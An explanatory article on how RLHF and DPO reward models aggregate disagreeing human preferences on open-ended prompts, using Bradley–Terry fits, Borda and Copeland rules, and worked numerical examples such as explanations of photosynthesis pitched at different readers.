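# How RLHF pulls answers to open-ended prompts toward what raters like on average

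## What happens to human ratings in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers collect human judgements of the model's answers, fit a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements as a single number, and then adjust the language model until its answers earn high numbers. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in early 2022 and ChatGPT later that year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists Claude, Llama and Nemotron among the model families that have since been trained this way. As of 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers train models on mathematics and code largely with automatic checks of correctness, and use human preferences for choices that such checks can't settle, such as tone, length, level of detail and what to include.

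An underdetermined prompt is a request that leaves open facts or preferences on which the best answer depends. For example, "explain photosynthesis", sent with nothing else, could come from a parent who wants two sentences to read to a seven-year-old, a pupil revising for an exam who wants the equation and the terms an examiner will look for, or a biochemistry student who wants the electron transport chain.

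Open-ended prompts are common. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) classifies about 57% of prompts in the InstructGPT data as open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. One of the paper's illustrative prompts asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for "my career", with no hint of what the career is.

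### From a guess about the asker to a score

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. A contractor answering the photosynthesis prompt has to decide what kind of reader to write for. OpenAI told the contractors to infer the user's intent as best they could and to skip tasks that were very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors were mostly not the people who had sent the prompts, so they could guess the intent wrong.

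The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise choices. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's crowdworkers instead wrote their own messages to the model and chose the better of two replies. These raters knew what they wanted when they wrote a message, but the training data contain only the conversation and the choice, so any intention they didn't type is lost.

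The team then fits the reward model. The usual fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise. It gives every answer a hidden score, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to that prompt, and $\succ$ means "beats". The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

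Nobody observes the scores, so the reward model has to estimate them from choices. Training minimises the logistic loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The reward model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and gives scores $r_\theta$. Each comparison in the collection $\mathcal{D}$ has an answer the rater chose, $y_c$, and one the rater turned down, $y_r$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all comparisons. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

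Suppose that 65 of 100 raters choose a school-level explanation of photosynthesis over a biochemical one, and 35 choose the reverse. No single gap between the two answers' scores fits every rater. The average loss is lowest when the gap is 0.62, because $\sigma(0.62)$ is about 65%. The gap therefore estimates how the raters would vote as a group. Anthropic's researchers checked this on real data and found that the percentages predicted by a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the actual choices very well.

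InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models that Ouyang and colleagues trained on some of the contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices with 72% accuracy, and those of contractors left out of training with 70%. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choice roughly as well as another contractor's choice would. Much of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement among the raters, which a larger network would not remove.

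In the last stage the developers optimise the language model against the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the collection of training prompts. $\pi$ is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score of the model's answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the log ratio of each answer's probability under the trained model to its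 probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much score is subtracted for a given amount of drift. (Many papers write $\beta$ for it, and some write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$.) A small $\lambda$ means strong optimisation. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used 0.05 for their summarisation models. At that weight, the penalty for making an answer ten times as probable as before is only about 0.12 points of score.

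*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing the model from collapsing to single high-scoring answers. By this stage, the raters' preferences have already been averaged, and optimisation pushes the model to put more probability on whatever scores best. Each answer has the same score whoever is asking, so the objective doesn't reward the model for serving the parent on one occasion and the biochemist on the next.

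### What drops out on the way

Developers first discard the rater's identity by pooling the comparisons anonymously. The reward model receives a prompt and an answer, with no record of who judged them or whom the judge had in mind. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. Without that context, the model can't distinguish a split between people with firm, opposite needs from a split among people who can't decide. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method as treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. The pool of raters can also be narrow. Anthropic's team reviewed its workforce and found that roughly 20 crowdworkers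 accounted for about 80% of the data.

RLHF also usually discards most of the information about how strongly raters preferred one reply to another. Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers record how much better one reply was, but the team dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. According to Lambert, reducing ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" is the most common practice. For Llama 2, Meta's team tried to keep some of the information by adding a term to the loss that pushed the two replies' scores further apart when raters had a stronger preference. It removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale.

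*Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs with several raters each, and found that raters disagreed over the better answer in about 39% of pairs, even after leaving out pairs on which nobody felt strongly. Developers often remove such disagreement from their data. For its open dataset *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA dropped about 10% of samples because raters' helpfulness scores lay more than two points apart on a five-point scale. For the successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five people judged each pair. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those diverged widely, because they judged that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Halpern and colleagues report that other developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting a model, which discards the minority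 votes.

Filtering out ratings that disagree with the rest is partly sound, since a rater who misread the question adds only error. But *HelpSteer2* acknowledges that differences can also come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and a filter based on agreement cannot distinguish these differences from mistakes. If the prompt is "explain photosynthesis", the outlying rating may well come from the rater who imagined explaining it to a child. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, for reasons of cost, so any disagreement went unrecorded. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in the InstructGPT paper that when labelers disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable".

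### Shortcuts: DPO and AI judges

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, relies on the fact that the scores can be recovered from the best model under the penalised objective. Up to a constant for each prompt, an answer's score equals $\lambda \log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, where the ratio measures how much more probable the answer has become than under the reference model. The Bradley–Terry model uses only score gaps between answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Developers can then put this expression into the logistic loss in place of the reward model's score and train the language model directly on the pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the comparison with the reference model implicitly keeps the penalty for drift. DPO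 is simpler and takes less compute, but it uses the same pooled pairs and the same objective, with averaging and optimisation combined in one step.

Language models also supply much of the feedback. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's early version of the idea, a model uses a written principle to choose between two answers, replacing the human choice. Lambert says one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one AI judgement less than a cent. He describes human data as noisy but with little bias, and AI data as the reverse. This difference matters for underdetermined prompts, because a judge model has no more information about the asker than a contractor has, and using one judge for a million pairs applies one fairly consistent taste to all of them. Leading laboratories still treat human ratings as a competitive advantage, according to Lambert, though the mix of human and AI feedback in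 current models is not public.

### Three meanings of "centre"

People who say that RLHF pulls a model toward the centre can mean quite different things. In an invented example that shows the differences, 100 raters score three explanations of photosynthesis from 1 to 7, with any score below 4 counting as a rejection. Forty-five raters picture the reader as a child, 20 as an exam candidate and 35 as a university student.

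| Explanation | Score from the 45 (child) | Score from the 20 (exam) | Score from the 35 (university) | Mean rating | Rejections | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3.0 | 55 | 45 |
| School-level | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.2 | 0 | 20 |
| Biochemical | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4.4 | 65 | 35 |

The biochemical explanation has the highest mean rating because 35 people like it very much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model fitted to numerical ratings by minimising the squared error converges on this mean over the hidden context. "Centre" here refers to the averaging of ratings, so the answer with the highest mean need not be moderate. In this case, nearly two thirds of the raters reject it.

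A compromise answer is one that few raters reject, though few may rank it first. The school-level explanation is an example, since nobody rejects it but only 20 raters like it best. It also wins both of its pairwise contests, 55 to 45 against the children's version and 65 to 35 against the biochemical one, since a pairwise vote doesn't measure how strongly the 35 feel. A Bradley–Terry fit to pairwise choices would rank it first because, under ideal conditions, such a fit ranks answers by Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

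The most common answer is different again, and it depends on whether one counts the raters' first choices or a language model's outputs. The children's explanation is the most common first choice, with 45. The model's most common output before any reward optimisation may just reflect the text the model learned from, and it need not be any rater's favourite.

None of the three is regression toward the mean in the statistical sense, which is the tendency of extreme results from a noisy measurement to be closer to the average when measured again. If a second rater scores every answer that one rater gave a 7, the average will usually fall, because some of the 7s came from luck or the first rater's particular taste. The answers are the same both times, whereas RLHF changes the answers, moving them toward whatever scores well, which can be an extreme answer if raters like it.

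## What does a reward model learn when raters want different things?

In the photosynthesis example, the biochemical explanation ranks first by mean rating, but the school-level one ranks first by pairwise choices. So what a reward model learns from raters who disagree depends on whether they rated answers numerically or chose between them. Numerical ratings are the simpler case, because a model fit to them by least squares learns their mean.

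Let $u(y,z)$ be the rating that answer $y$ gets from a rater with hidden context $z$, such as the kind of reader the rater has in mind, and let $\bar u(y)$ be the mean of those ratings. If the reward model gives the answer a score $r(y)$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[(r(y)-u(y,z))^2\big] = \big(r(y)-\bar u(y)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_z\big[u(y,z)\big]$$

The variance term doesn't depend on the score $r(y)$, so the error is smallest when $r(y)$ equals the mean. More ratings improve the estimate of the mean but don't shrink the variance, which comes from real differences between raters.

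The variance in ratings depends on how much the prompt leaves open. The children's explanation of photosynthesis has a mean rating of 3.0, though nobody rated it 3, and a standard deviation of 1.8. If the prompt had been "explain photosynthesis to my seven-year-old", all 100 raters would have pictured a child and given the same explanation a 5. The school-level explanation has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The reward model outputs only the means, 3.0 and 4.2, so its scores don't show that raters disagreed much more about the children's explanation.

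Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, write the value of an answer to a bare prompt as an average over contexts:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\; u\big((x,c),\,y\big)$$

Here $c$ is a context the asker might have added to the prompt $x$, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of that context given the prompt. They argue that many, perhaps most, pairwise judgements would reverse in some other context. To test whether models' judgements change accordingly, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate more than 20,000 paired examples in which the context determines which of two answers is better. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One criterion favors the essay with verified nutritional and historical facts, and the other favors the essay that covers the economic impact on the food industry.

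The raters' guesses about who is asking determine how much weight a reward model gives each context. If biochemistry students send most of the real prompts but 45 of 100 raters imagine a child asking, ratings made with a child in mind still count for 45% of the mean.

### From choices to Borda scores

Most RLHF data consist of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues model them by assuming that each rater picks the answer with the higher $u$, and that ties split evenly. $P(y \succ y')$ is then the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. In this notation, an answer's Borda score is

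$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

$D$ is the pool from which developers draw answers for comparison. The Borda count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. Under his rule, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival the voter ranks lower.

The Borda theorem, by which a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers in the order of these scores, assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from the pool, and a reward model free to give each answer any score at all. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. For a single prompt, the average logistic loss is

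$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big]$$

Differentiating with respect to the score of one answer $y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big) - P(y\succ y')\Big]$$

where $D(y)$ is the chance of drawing $y$ from the pool. At the best fit, $r^*$, this derivative is zero for every answer, so

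$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\Big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\Big]$$

The left side is how often raters prefer $y$, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts they will. If we replace $r^*(y)$ on the right with a variable $t$, we get the same function of $t$ for every answer, and it always increases with $t$ because $\sigma$ does. So one answer has a higher Borda score than another if and only if it has a higher fitted score.

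If every rater prefers one answer to all the others, the loss keeps falling as that answer's score grows, so no finite score is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a unique solution, and show that the scores still rank the answers in Borda order.

The mathematics is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and to hidden context.

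The two kinds of data can disagree, for example when 60% of raters give answer A a 5, the other 40% give it a 1, and everyone gives answer B a 4.

| Answer | Rating from the 60% | Rating from the 40% | Mean rating | Share who choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3.4 | 60% |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 40% |

A reward model fitted to the ratings scores B higher, 4 against 3.4. One fitted to the choices scores A higher, by $\ln(0.6/0.4) = \ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. The raters and their opinions are the same in both cases. Each rater in the majority prefers A by one point and each rater in the minority prefers B by three, but their choices show only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

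### When do choices recover the mean?

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that choices and mean ratings put answers in the same order under a fairly strict condition (their Theorem 3.2). The deviations of ratings from each answer's mean must be independent between answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. A further technical requirement is that even a small lead in the mean has some effect on the choices. An answer with a higher mean then has the same distribution of ratings as one with a lower mean, but shifted upward. It loses no more often to any third answer than the lower-mean answer does, and it wins more than half of the comparisons between the two.

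Raters who are merely careless may come close to meeting the condition if their errors are about equally large for every answer. An underdetermined prompt produces disagreement between raters with different needs, which doesn't meet the condition. Ratings of the biochemical explanation of photosynthesis range from 3 to 7, and ratings of the school-level one only from 4 to 5, so the deviations have different distributions. They aren't independent either, since the raters who give the biochemical explanation a 7 give the children's explanation a 1.

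A reward model can rank answers wrongly even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher mean, unlike in the case of A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with a second example. Answer C gets a 10 from 60% of raters and a 0 from the rest. Answer D gets a 3 from 90% and a 1 from the remaining 10%, who are among those who gave C a 0. Answer E gets a 2 from everyone. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2, and the majority agrees with that order on every pair: 60% prefer C to D, 60% prefer C to E and 90% prefer D to E. But against a randomly drawn rival, C wins 60% of the time and D wins 65%, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts D first. The fitted scores are about 1.17 for D, 1.03 for C and 0 for E. With those scores, the reward model predicts that 46% of raters will choose C over D, when 60% do. No set of three scores can reproduce all three percentages, so the fitted scores are a compromise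 between them.

A better method of fitting the reward model can't solve the problem in general. In the counterexample behind Theorem 3.4, everyone in two populations values one answer at 0. Half of the first population values a second answer at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. Half of the second population values it at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split evenly when they choose between the two answers, so their choices look the same no matter how many are collected. Any method that turns this data into a fixed ranking must get at least one of the populations wrong. Halpern and colleagues note that the same holds if raters choose with some randomness, unless the chance of choosing an answer rises linearly with how much more the rater values it than the other. The logistic function isn't linear, because it flattens out as it approaches 100%.

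Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) studied how much value can be lost when raters want different things. In their model, each rater values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with steepness $\eta$. The larger $\eta$ is, the more reliably a rater picks the answer they value more. When $\eta$ is large, always giving the answer with the highest Borda score can, in the worst case, yield a mean value at least about $\eta$ times smaller than the best achievable. But no method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a factor better than about $\eta/2$, so some of the loss comes from collecting only choices, however developers use them.

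Choices do carry some information about strength of feeling, through an answer's rank among the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues (Proposition 3.5) show that the Borda score can be written as

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[F_z\big(u(y,z)\big)\big]$$

$F_z(u)$ is the share of answers that a rater with hidden context $z$ values below $u$, with ties counting half. Each rater contributes the answer's percentile in their own ranking instead of the rating itself, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in a mean rating. For example, if a rater's values follow a bell curve, an answer that moves from average to one standard deviation above average rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but one that moves from two standard deviations above to three rises only from about the 98th to just under the 100th.

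If the 35 raters who picture a university student had given the biochemical explanation a 4.5 instead of a 7, its mean score would have fallen from 4.4 to 3.5, but no rater's choices would have changed.

Whether this is a fault depends on the case. It works against a minority with a strong need, such as low-income students who want a college-advice chatbot to tell them about grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a mean gives them more influence.

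They tested the theory on artificial data. The alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1, and the hidden context was equivalent to a coin flip. An alternative $a$ below 0.8 was worth $a$ either way, while one at 0.8 or above was worth $2a$ on heads and zero on tails. The mean value is $a$ across the whole range, so a model that learned means would rank 1 highest. The Borda score climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8, drops to 0.45 at 0.8 and recovers only to 0.55 at 1. An alternative at 1 therefore ranks level with one at 0.45, because on tails it loses to almost everything below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores, not the means. With a single number as input and plenty of data, this test is close to the theorem's ideal case, so it mainly confirms that ordinary training finds the solution the theorem describes.

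### The pool of answers and the labels

Real training departs from the ideal case in several ways, one of which concerns the pool of answers. If C and D were the only answers, C would come first by 60 to 40. D overtakes C only because E is in the pool and D beats E more often than C does. Adding a reworded copy of E would raise D's average to 73% and leave C's at 60%, even though nobody's opinion of C or D had changed. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) that standard Bradley–Terry fitting is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They consider the problem especially natural for language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. An answer's score can therefore depend on what else the model happened to write.

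The ranking also depends on how developers label the pairs. If they take a majority vote on each pair before fitting, a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split get the same label. The fit then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two of five people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Across all individual choices, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red is the Borda winner. But blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so blue is the Copeland winner.

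Majority-vote labels also change the size of the gaps between scores. If the data contain the 60–40 split between A and B, the best-fitting gap is 0.41. If every label says that A won, a larger gap always gives a lower loss, so the gap keeps growing until training ends or a penalty on large scores stops it.

The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue best falsely ranked red below green, blue would win with 6 points, against 5 for green and 4 for red. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses that we should expect RLHF to inherit from Borda.

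*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Jiancong Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF respects pairwise majorities when each pair has only one label, as most InstructGPT comparisons did. Each pair then has a single recorded winner, much as it would after a majority vote. But if a question divides people 60–40, a randomly chosen rater sides with the minority 40% of the time. A reward model trained on many similar pairs will probably still learn this split, which would move it back toward the Borda count.

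Developers can choose the voting rule to some extent, but their data limit the choice. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents loss functions meant to recover the Copeland rule, or the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual choices. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that award points by position in each rater's ranking, Borda is the only one that developers can compute from pairwise percentages. With three or more answers, developers can't always tell from these percentages which answer the most people rank first.

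### Overruling a unanimous preference

An ideal reward model, which can set each answer's score separately, always ranks one answer above another if every rater prefers it. Raters choose the preferred answer over any third answer at least as often as they choose the other one over that third answer, so the preferred answer has a higher Borda score. A real reward model can't set each score separately, because it computes all of them from one set of parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can make it misrank a pair on which all raters agree.

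They study linear reward models, which score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Their counterexample has six answers with two features each, and two groups of raters who disagree on every pair except one, whose answers are nearly identical. The best fit ranks that pair in the opposite order to both groups, under both the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the proof, but they say the result still holds with the correct value.

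Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure using an example with one rater and a limit on the total size of the weights. To put numbers on their example, suppose the features are detail and clarity, and the rater cares twice as much about clarity. The first answer is one unit more detailed than the second and equally clear. The third is 0.1 units less detailed than the second and 0.1 units clearer, so the rater slightly prefers it to the second. The first answer differs greatly in detail from the other two, so its comparisons with them dominate the loss. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts about 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on clarity. The model then scores the third answer 0.09 below the second, even though the rater prefers the third.

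Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a "budget", which goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences. Without the limit, the model could satisfy a single consistent rater by making the weights as large as necessary. When raters disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because a large gap between two scores increases the training loss whenever some raters chose the lower-scored answer. This keeps the weights from growing too large.

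More flexible models can have the same problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it persists for polynomial scores of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two up, given suitable bounds on the parameters. Three raters are enough to produce it. It can also occur with majority-vote labels, since Ge and colleagues show that every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can overrule a unanimous preference. The choice of comparisons can help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear models respect unanimous preferences when the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly in all directions, though the models can still go against majorities.

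These results prove that the failure can happen, but they rely on examples built to produce it. The linear theory also leaves out feature learning, although production reward models usually learn their features along with the final weights, and complete agreement among many raters is rare. Some evidence suggests that the problem also occurs outside constructed examples. On a real dataset that records each rater's labels, Nasipuri and colleagues reduced the combined number of violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% compared with a linear Bradley–Terry model.

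Averaging can also preserve a strong consensus. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study raters with different goals who all put safety first. They prove that, with unlimited data, a single reward model scores every safe course of action above every unsafe one. They also trained reward models on two simulated movement tasks in which the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others. These models scored safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour and, among the safe options, gave higher scores to the behaviour the majority preferred.

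## When does the middle answer score highest, and when does the majority's?

Whether RLHF favours the middle answer depends largely on how raters feel about answers that aren't quite what they wanted. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from plain to technical. The plain answer is ideal for 35% of raters, the middle answer for 30% and the technical answer for 35%.

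If raters like an answer less the further it lies from their ideal, the middle answer beats the plain one 65 to 35, because everyone who wanted a technical answer votes for the middle one. It beats the technical answer by the same margin, so its Borda score is 0.65. The plain and technical answers each get 35% against the middle one and 50% against each other, since raters in the middle are equally far from both and split evenly, so each has a Borda score of 0.425. The middle answer also has the highest average rating if a rating is 1 minus the distance, with 0.72 against 0.60 for each of the others.

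If raters care only about an exact match and choose at random between two answers that both miss, the middle answer wins 47.5% of the time against the answer at either end. It gets the votes of the 30% of raters who wanted it and half of the 35% who wanted the opposite end from its rival.

| Answer | Share who want it | Borda score, distance | Mean rating, distance | Borda score, exact match | Mean rating, exact match |
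|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (0.1) | 35% | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.5125 | 0.35 |
| Middle (0.5) | 30% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| Technical (0.9) | 35% | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.5125 | 0.35 |

A Bradley–Terry fit would score the middle answer 0.62 above the ends in the distance case and 0.10 below them in the exact-match case. Optimisation then enlarges the lead in both cases.

The two cases differ only in how raters choose between two answers when neither is their ideal. The middle answer scores highest once about 57% of the raters who want one end would choose the middle over the opposite end, so even a fairly weak preference for the closer answer is enough.

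Readers probably like an answer less the further it is from the length, formality or level of detail they want. Someone who wants two sentences would usually rather get a paragraph than two pages. Other facts that a prompt leaves out have no halfway point. Someone who asks how to take a screenshot without naming a device needs the steps for that device, and a blend of Windows and Mac steps wouldn't work on either. The steps for the most common device should then score highest, unless another candidate answer covers both devices and takes only a little longer to read.

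### How large a majority does it take?

With distance tastes, even an answer that most raters want may not score highest. Suppose 52% of raters want the plain answer, 20% the middle one and 28% the technical one. The plain answer beats the middle one 52 to 48 and the technical one 62 to 38, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other head to head. But the middle answer has a higher Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57, because it loses only narrowly to the plain answer and beats the technical one 72 to 28. In this three-answer set-up, an answer at one end has the highest Borda score only if its share of first choices exceeds a half plus a quarter of the middle group's share, which here is 55%.

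*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this failure to pick the Condorcet winner among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda. The plain answer would come first if developers took a majority vote on each pair before fitting. If ratings fall in proportion to distance, it would also have the highest mean rating, 0.696 against 0.68. So in this case, individual choices favour the middle more than ratings do.

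### The mean, the median and the most common ideal

Ratings can also favour the middle more than choices do, because a mean rating depends on how fast ratings fall with distance. Let $z$ be a rater's ideal and $a$ an answer anywhere on the scale. If the rating is $1-(a-z)^2$, the mean rating is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[1-(a-z)^2\big] = 1-(a-\bar z)^2-\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $\bar z$ is the mean ideal. The variance doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer lies exactly at the mean ideal.

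If ratings fall in proportion to an answer's distance from each rater's ideal, the median ideal gets the highest mean rating. Moving an answer a small step up the scale brings it closer to every ideal above it and takes it farther from every ideal below it by the same amount, so the step raises the mean rating as long as more ideals lie above than below. If only an exact match counts, an answer's mean rating is the share of raters who want precisely that answer, so the most common ideal scores highest.

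Squaring the distance gives raters with unusual ideals a stronger pull. Balinski and Laraki's *Judge: Don't Vote!* quotes the statistician Francis Galton's 1907 complaint about juries that settle a sum of money by averaging their estimates. He said this gives voting power to "'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", and recommended the median estimate instead.

The three rules can lead to very different answers for the same group of raters. If 60% of raters have their ideal at 0.2 and 40% at 0.9, the mean ideal is 0.48, while the median and the most common ideal are both 0.2.

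| Answer | Mean rating, squared distance | Mean rating, distance | Mean rating, exact match | Borda score, either distance taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

With squared-distance tastes, a reward model fitted to ratings would put 0.48 first, although no rater likes that answer best. The last column assumes the rival answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each rater picks the closer of two answers, as they would with either distance taste. The 60% then pick the answer at 0.2 over every rival, while the other 40% pick it only over rivals below 0.2, a fifth of the total. Its Borda score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68, the highest on the scale, so a reward model fitted to these choices would put the majority's answer first.

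The majority's answer wins only if raters reliably choose the answer they prefer. Suppose each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are that rater's own squared-distance ratings. These ratings never differ by more than about 0.8, and over that range the logistic function is almost a straight line, so the choices roughly track mean ratings. The middle answer, at 0.48, then beats the majority's, at 0.2, with Borda scores of 0.52 and 0.50. Even with many raters, hesitant choices can therefore favor the middle answer over the majority's.

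### Does the Borda score reward bland answers?

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the response that no subgroup strongly objects to. They also cite a classic criticism, which they trace to Balinski and Laraki, that an answer everyone mildly approves of can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others dislike.

Suppose the prompt is "write a short poem" and the pool contains three distinctive poems and a conventional one. Each distinctive poem is the favourite of a third of the raters, and everyone ranks the conventional poem second. The conventional poem beats each of the others two to one, so its Borda score is 0.67, while each of theirs is 0.44. If raters value their favourite at 10, the conventional poem at 4 and the other two at 2, the conventional poem should lose by mean rating, because each distinctive poem averages 4.67. If they value the conventional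 poem at 9 instead, it clearly should win, but raters would make the same choices between poems in both cases.

Real voters differ in this way too. In an experiment alongside the 2007 French presidential election, Balinski and Laraki found that a third of voters had no single favourite, and that different voters saw quite different merit in their first choices, second choices and so on.

Still, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a good argument for Borda's points in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. He imagined voters who score each candidate in proportion to merit but report only the order. If every set of scores that fits the order is equally likely, the average scores rise in equal steps from last place to first, as Borda points do, so Borda points are the best available guess at the merits. The guess goes wrong when the steps are unequal in the same way for most voters,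 as when everyone ranks the conventional poem second but thinks it much worse than their first choice.

Laplace also worried that voters might rank their favourite's most dangerous rival last, which "gives too great an advantage to the candidates of mediocre merit". Suppose 49% of voters prefer A to B, 49% prefer B to A, and both groups think little of M, the favourite of the other 2%. If everyone ranks honestly, M's Borda score is 0.02. If each large group puts its rival last, M's score rises to 0.51, and A and B get just under 0.50 each. According to Laplace, the societies that had adopted Borda's method gave it up. Paid raters who see two answers at a time have much less reason to vote this way, so honest but lukewarm approval is probably the larger concern for RLHF.

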